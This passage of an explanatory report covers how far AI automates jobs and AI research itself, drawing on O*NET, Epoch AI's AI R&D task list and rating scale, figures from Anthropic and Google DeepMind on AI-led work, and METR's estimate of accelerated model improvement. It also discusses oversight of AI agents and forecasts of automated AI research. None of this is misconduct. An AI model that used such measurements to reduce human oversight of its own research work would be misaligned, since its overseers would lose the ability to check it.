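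The forecasters' expectations differ from exposure scores for some occupations. They expect only a mild decline in the number of teachers, whose exposure is high, because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. They expect robots to replace more warehouse workers by 2035, although those jobs have low exposure scores. Their forecasts match the scores for lawyers, software developers and sales representatives, where they expect large declines.

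Metaculus will settle its questions about individual occupations with BLS's wage and employment survey, which uses SOC codes. The next edition of the SOC arrives in 2028, in the middle of the forecast period, so Metaculus will use crosswalks to convert later figures to the 2025 categories. If a new code for people who supervise AI agents draws workers from several old occupations, the crosswalk will have to reassign them to those occupations, and the result may depend on how it divides them.

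BLS also advises caution in using this survey to follow trends, because it collects data over a three-year cycle. The figure for May 2030 will include responses from as early as November 2027. If employers cut a large number of jobs in 2029, the survey will at first understate the decline.

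## A task list for AI research itself

Davidson's feedback loop speeds up sharply if AI automates AI research, which could lead to a burst of progress that forecasters call an intelligence explosion. But automating AI research would barely change an economy-wide automation share. The closest American occupation to AI researcher had 40,300 employees in 2024, or about one worker in 4,000, so automating all of their work would raise the share by less than 0.03 percentage points.

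### What O\*NET lists for computer scientists

The relevant O\*NET OnLine page, *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, lists fifteen tasks. About half involve running a project or department, such as approving budgets, assigning work and taking part in staffing decisions. Another is maintaining computer networks. None mentions running an experiment or training a model. The page lists PyTorch and TensorFlow, which researchers use to build AI models, among the occupation's software, but it classifies PyTorch as a database query tool.

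Most of an AI researcher's day falls under one or two very broad task statements, such as "Apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology". If AI ran all of a company's experiments but people still chose them, a rater might score that statement as half automated. With fifteen tasks of equal weight, the occupation's automation share would rise by only about 3 percentage points, although the company's research would have changed greatly.

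This is partly because O\*NET has to cover the whole economy, so it can't be expected to describe a few companies' work in detail.

### Epoch AI's list

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a separate task list for the companies that build the most advanced models. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled its more than sixty tasks from earlier research and their own brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories that cover the research cycle. Envisioning's glossary entry *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists them as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

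Each category has inputs and outputs. For Run, the input might be a benchmark with all the software it needs, and the output would be the final results. Run has three branches:

| Branch | The work |
|---|---|
| 4.1 Monitoring runs | Watch training and evaluation runs in progress, catch problems and get the run back on course |
| 4.2 Hardware infrastructure operations | Keep large clusters of chips healthy and busy, and get them working again quickly after a fault |
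| 4.3 Inference reliability engineering | Keep the models that customers are using stable and fast |

The individual tasks are one level below these. Denain and colleagues split a task if they thought AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They went into more detail on work that takes "taste", such as deciding whether to try a promising training method on a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it. They also considered organizing the list by stages of model development, but tasks like writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

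They rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it. The hypothetical examples in the last column show what each rating could mean for monitoring a training run.

| Rating | Role of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | An engineer watches the charts alone |
| 1 | Marginal | She asks AI what an error message means |
| 2 | Assists | AI summarizes the night's logs, and she checks everything |
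| 3 | Collaborates | AI finds a fault and drafts a fix, and she decides what to do |
| 4 | Leads | AI handles the faults, and she supervises and approves each restart |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI keeps the run going, and hardly anyone looks |

Only level 5 comes close to automation in the strict sense. Averaging the ratings would hide this, because a rise from 1 to 2 would count as much as one from 4 to 5, even though only the second removes the engineer.

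Denain and colleagues call the ratings quite subjective and expect others to find better methods, such as companies' internal benchmarks. They also point out that AI may not need to do every task on the list. For example, human researchers write memos to share what they have learned, but AI systems may communicate in other ways.

A more serious caveat is that AI may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a list of human tasks would miss. For example, people choose experiments carefully because they have time for only a few. If AI agents could easily run a thousand and keep whatever worked, the rating for choosing experiments might stay at level 2 while research sped up enormously. Ratings could also rise without research speeding up much, if AI reached level 5 on fifty-five of sixty tasks but still had to wait for people to do the other five.

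### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measurements: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power among different uses. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company described its methods so that other developers could measure the same things.

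"Led" means people still supervised the work, so the share that AI did without anyone's involvement must have been lower than 26%, possibly much lower. Wheatley describes the risk as a shift from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads", which are also the names of levels 3 and 4 in Epoch AI's rubric.

Google DeepMind published its own figures in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The remaining 12%, and the equivalent 26% at Anthropic, are not reliable measures of how much of the work AI did.

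The two figures use different thresholds, though. Suppose a company rates 100 equal pieces of work on Epoch AI's scale, and ten get a 5, twenty get a 4 and the rest get 3 or less. The company can truthfully report both that AI led 30% of its work and that 90% needed a person to steer or contribute, because work can be rated 4 even if a person corrects AI along the way.

They also count different things. Anthropic's figure covers research and development as a whole, including work that never becomes code. Google DeepMind's counts code changes, so, like any count of tasks, it depends on how finely the work is divided. The published figures therefore don't show whether Google DeepMind is behind Anthropic, level with it or ahead.

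Google DeepMind's own statements also differ. In October it reported no significant speed-up from AI. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI helping to improve itself was a major factor in the quality and release pace of the Gemini 4 models. The company launched four of them between October 13 and November 18, so he may have been describing something more recent than the October report covered. But the October statement rests on a measured index, which is stronger evidence than an interview about new products.

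### From a share of the work to a speed

If AI did 26% of a company's research without taking any of the researchers' time, and they spread the time saved evenly over the rest, the company would do 35% more research (1/0.74). The same arithmetic gives a tenfold gain if AI does 90%. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed in October 2025 that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that isn't worth much.

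Anthropic's experience up to the summer of 2026 roughly fits that guess. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. It also said that AI made research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed.

One reader of Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. The same problem arises with the policy analyst whose office asked for three times as many drafts. It is probably worse in AI research, where people can always think of another experiment.

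Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR directly measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

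Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the 1.9 estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August, though model scores don't directly measure the speed of research.

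A task list could help explain such an estimate. Globaia, a website that summarized METR's findings, reports that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. With ratings for each task, METR could have shown which parts those were and whether AI was getting closer to doing them.

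### Extending a line on a graph

Most forecasts of when AI will automate AI research extend a trend. The essay series *Situational Awareness*, which Epoch AI cites as a forecast based on computing power, extends the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) five years ahead, to the point where its author expects AI to match a researcher.

The weak part of forecasting automated AI research from compute growth is the estimate of how much compute it takes. Suppose two forecasters agree that effective compute grows tenfold every year. If one thinks automating AI research takes 1,000 times today's level and the other thinks it takes 100,000 times, the first will predict it in three years and the second in five.

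Compute is easier to verify than most things because it depends on physical chips. But METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, so a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed it.

Pretraining loss also provides a precise trend. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before the second stage teaches it to solve problems and write code. In November 2026, OpenAI published its loss trend and proposed that developers use loss to set limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but it doesn't measure any progress made in the second stage.

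The other common method tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR hired programmers and timed them on tasks such as speeding up a program for testing financial trades, which took about eight hours. By this measure, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could do tasks that took programmers about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that took about three hours.

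The forecast depends heavily on how fast task length doubles. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, task length used to double every seven months and more recently doubled about every four. Getting from three hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 5.8 doublings. Starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, that would take until the end of 2028 at the slower rate and until mid-2027 at the faster one.

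Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's task lengths sped up by 40% in October 2024. Extending either trend from 2023 would have underestimated later progress.

The tasks in METR's test are also tidier than research. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. Long tasks are hard to test because timing people on work that takes them a month would presumably be slow and very expensive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

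Forecasters have also started to project task shares forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. Anthropic's figures for February and August are enough to show how much such a forecast depends on the shape of the curve. The table uses 1% as February's share.

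| Curve through the two points | Claude leads 50% | Claude leads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| S-curve, as in the spread of many technologies | October 2026 | January 2027 |

Both curves assume that the remaining work is no harder for AI than the work it already leads, apart from the slowdown at the top of the S-curve. That may be wrong, because researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. If they were right, the share could rise quickly while AI takes on the engineering and then stall.

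With a task list, forecasters could project a separate trend for each kind of work instead of one for all of it. Anthropic has already gathered some evidence on ideas by comparing Claude's choice of what to do next with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. So this kind of judgment was improving too, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether it will keep pace with coding.

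### What regular ratings would need

Developers have the best information about their own research but also have reasons to make it look faster or slower than it is. Surveying their staff doesn't solve this. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Using a company's own models as raters avoids these problems, but the result may depend on the choice of model, as exposure scores do.

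Outside raters need access to what happens inside the company and the right to publish what they find. METR got much of that access but was less free to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Ratings on a common task list might be easier to publish, since "AI leads the monitoring of training runs" reveals much less than a description of how it does so.

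An outside reviewer can disagree with a company even when both have seen the same data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The definitions would also have to stay fixed. Each developer would need the same task list, the same test for whether AI "leads" a task, and the same weights for the tasks. The obvious weight is the hours that people would have needed without AI. Epoch AI has tried to estimate these hours from outside the company for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, whose code is public. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer working alone without AI would need to reproduce each change. By these estimates, on a small but growing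 fraction of working days, a contributor's changes would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours.

Anyone can repeat that analysis, which is a great advantage, but it covers one project and only work that ends up as code.

AI research changes quickly, so the list will need new tasks. Raters could score one period with both the old and new lists, as statisticians do when an occupational classification changes. They would also need to record tasks that AI agents do but no person ever did, or the list would omit the routes that worry Denain and colleagues.

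Finally, the ratings would have to be frequent. If Anthropic had measured its research only once a year, in February, its latest figure would still be under 1%. On the straight line in the table, the next February's figure would be about 50%.
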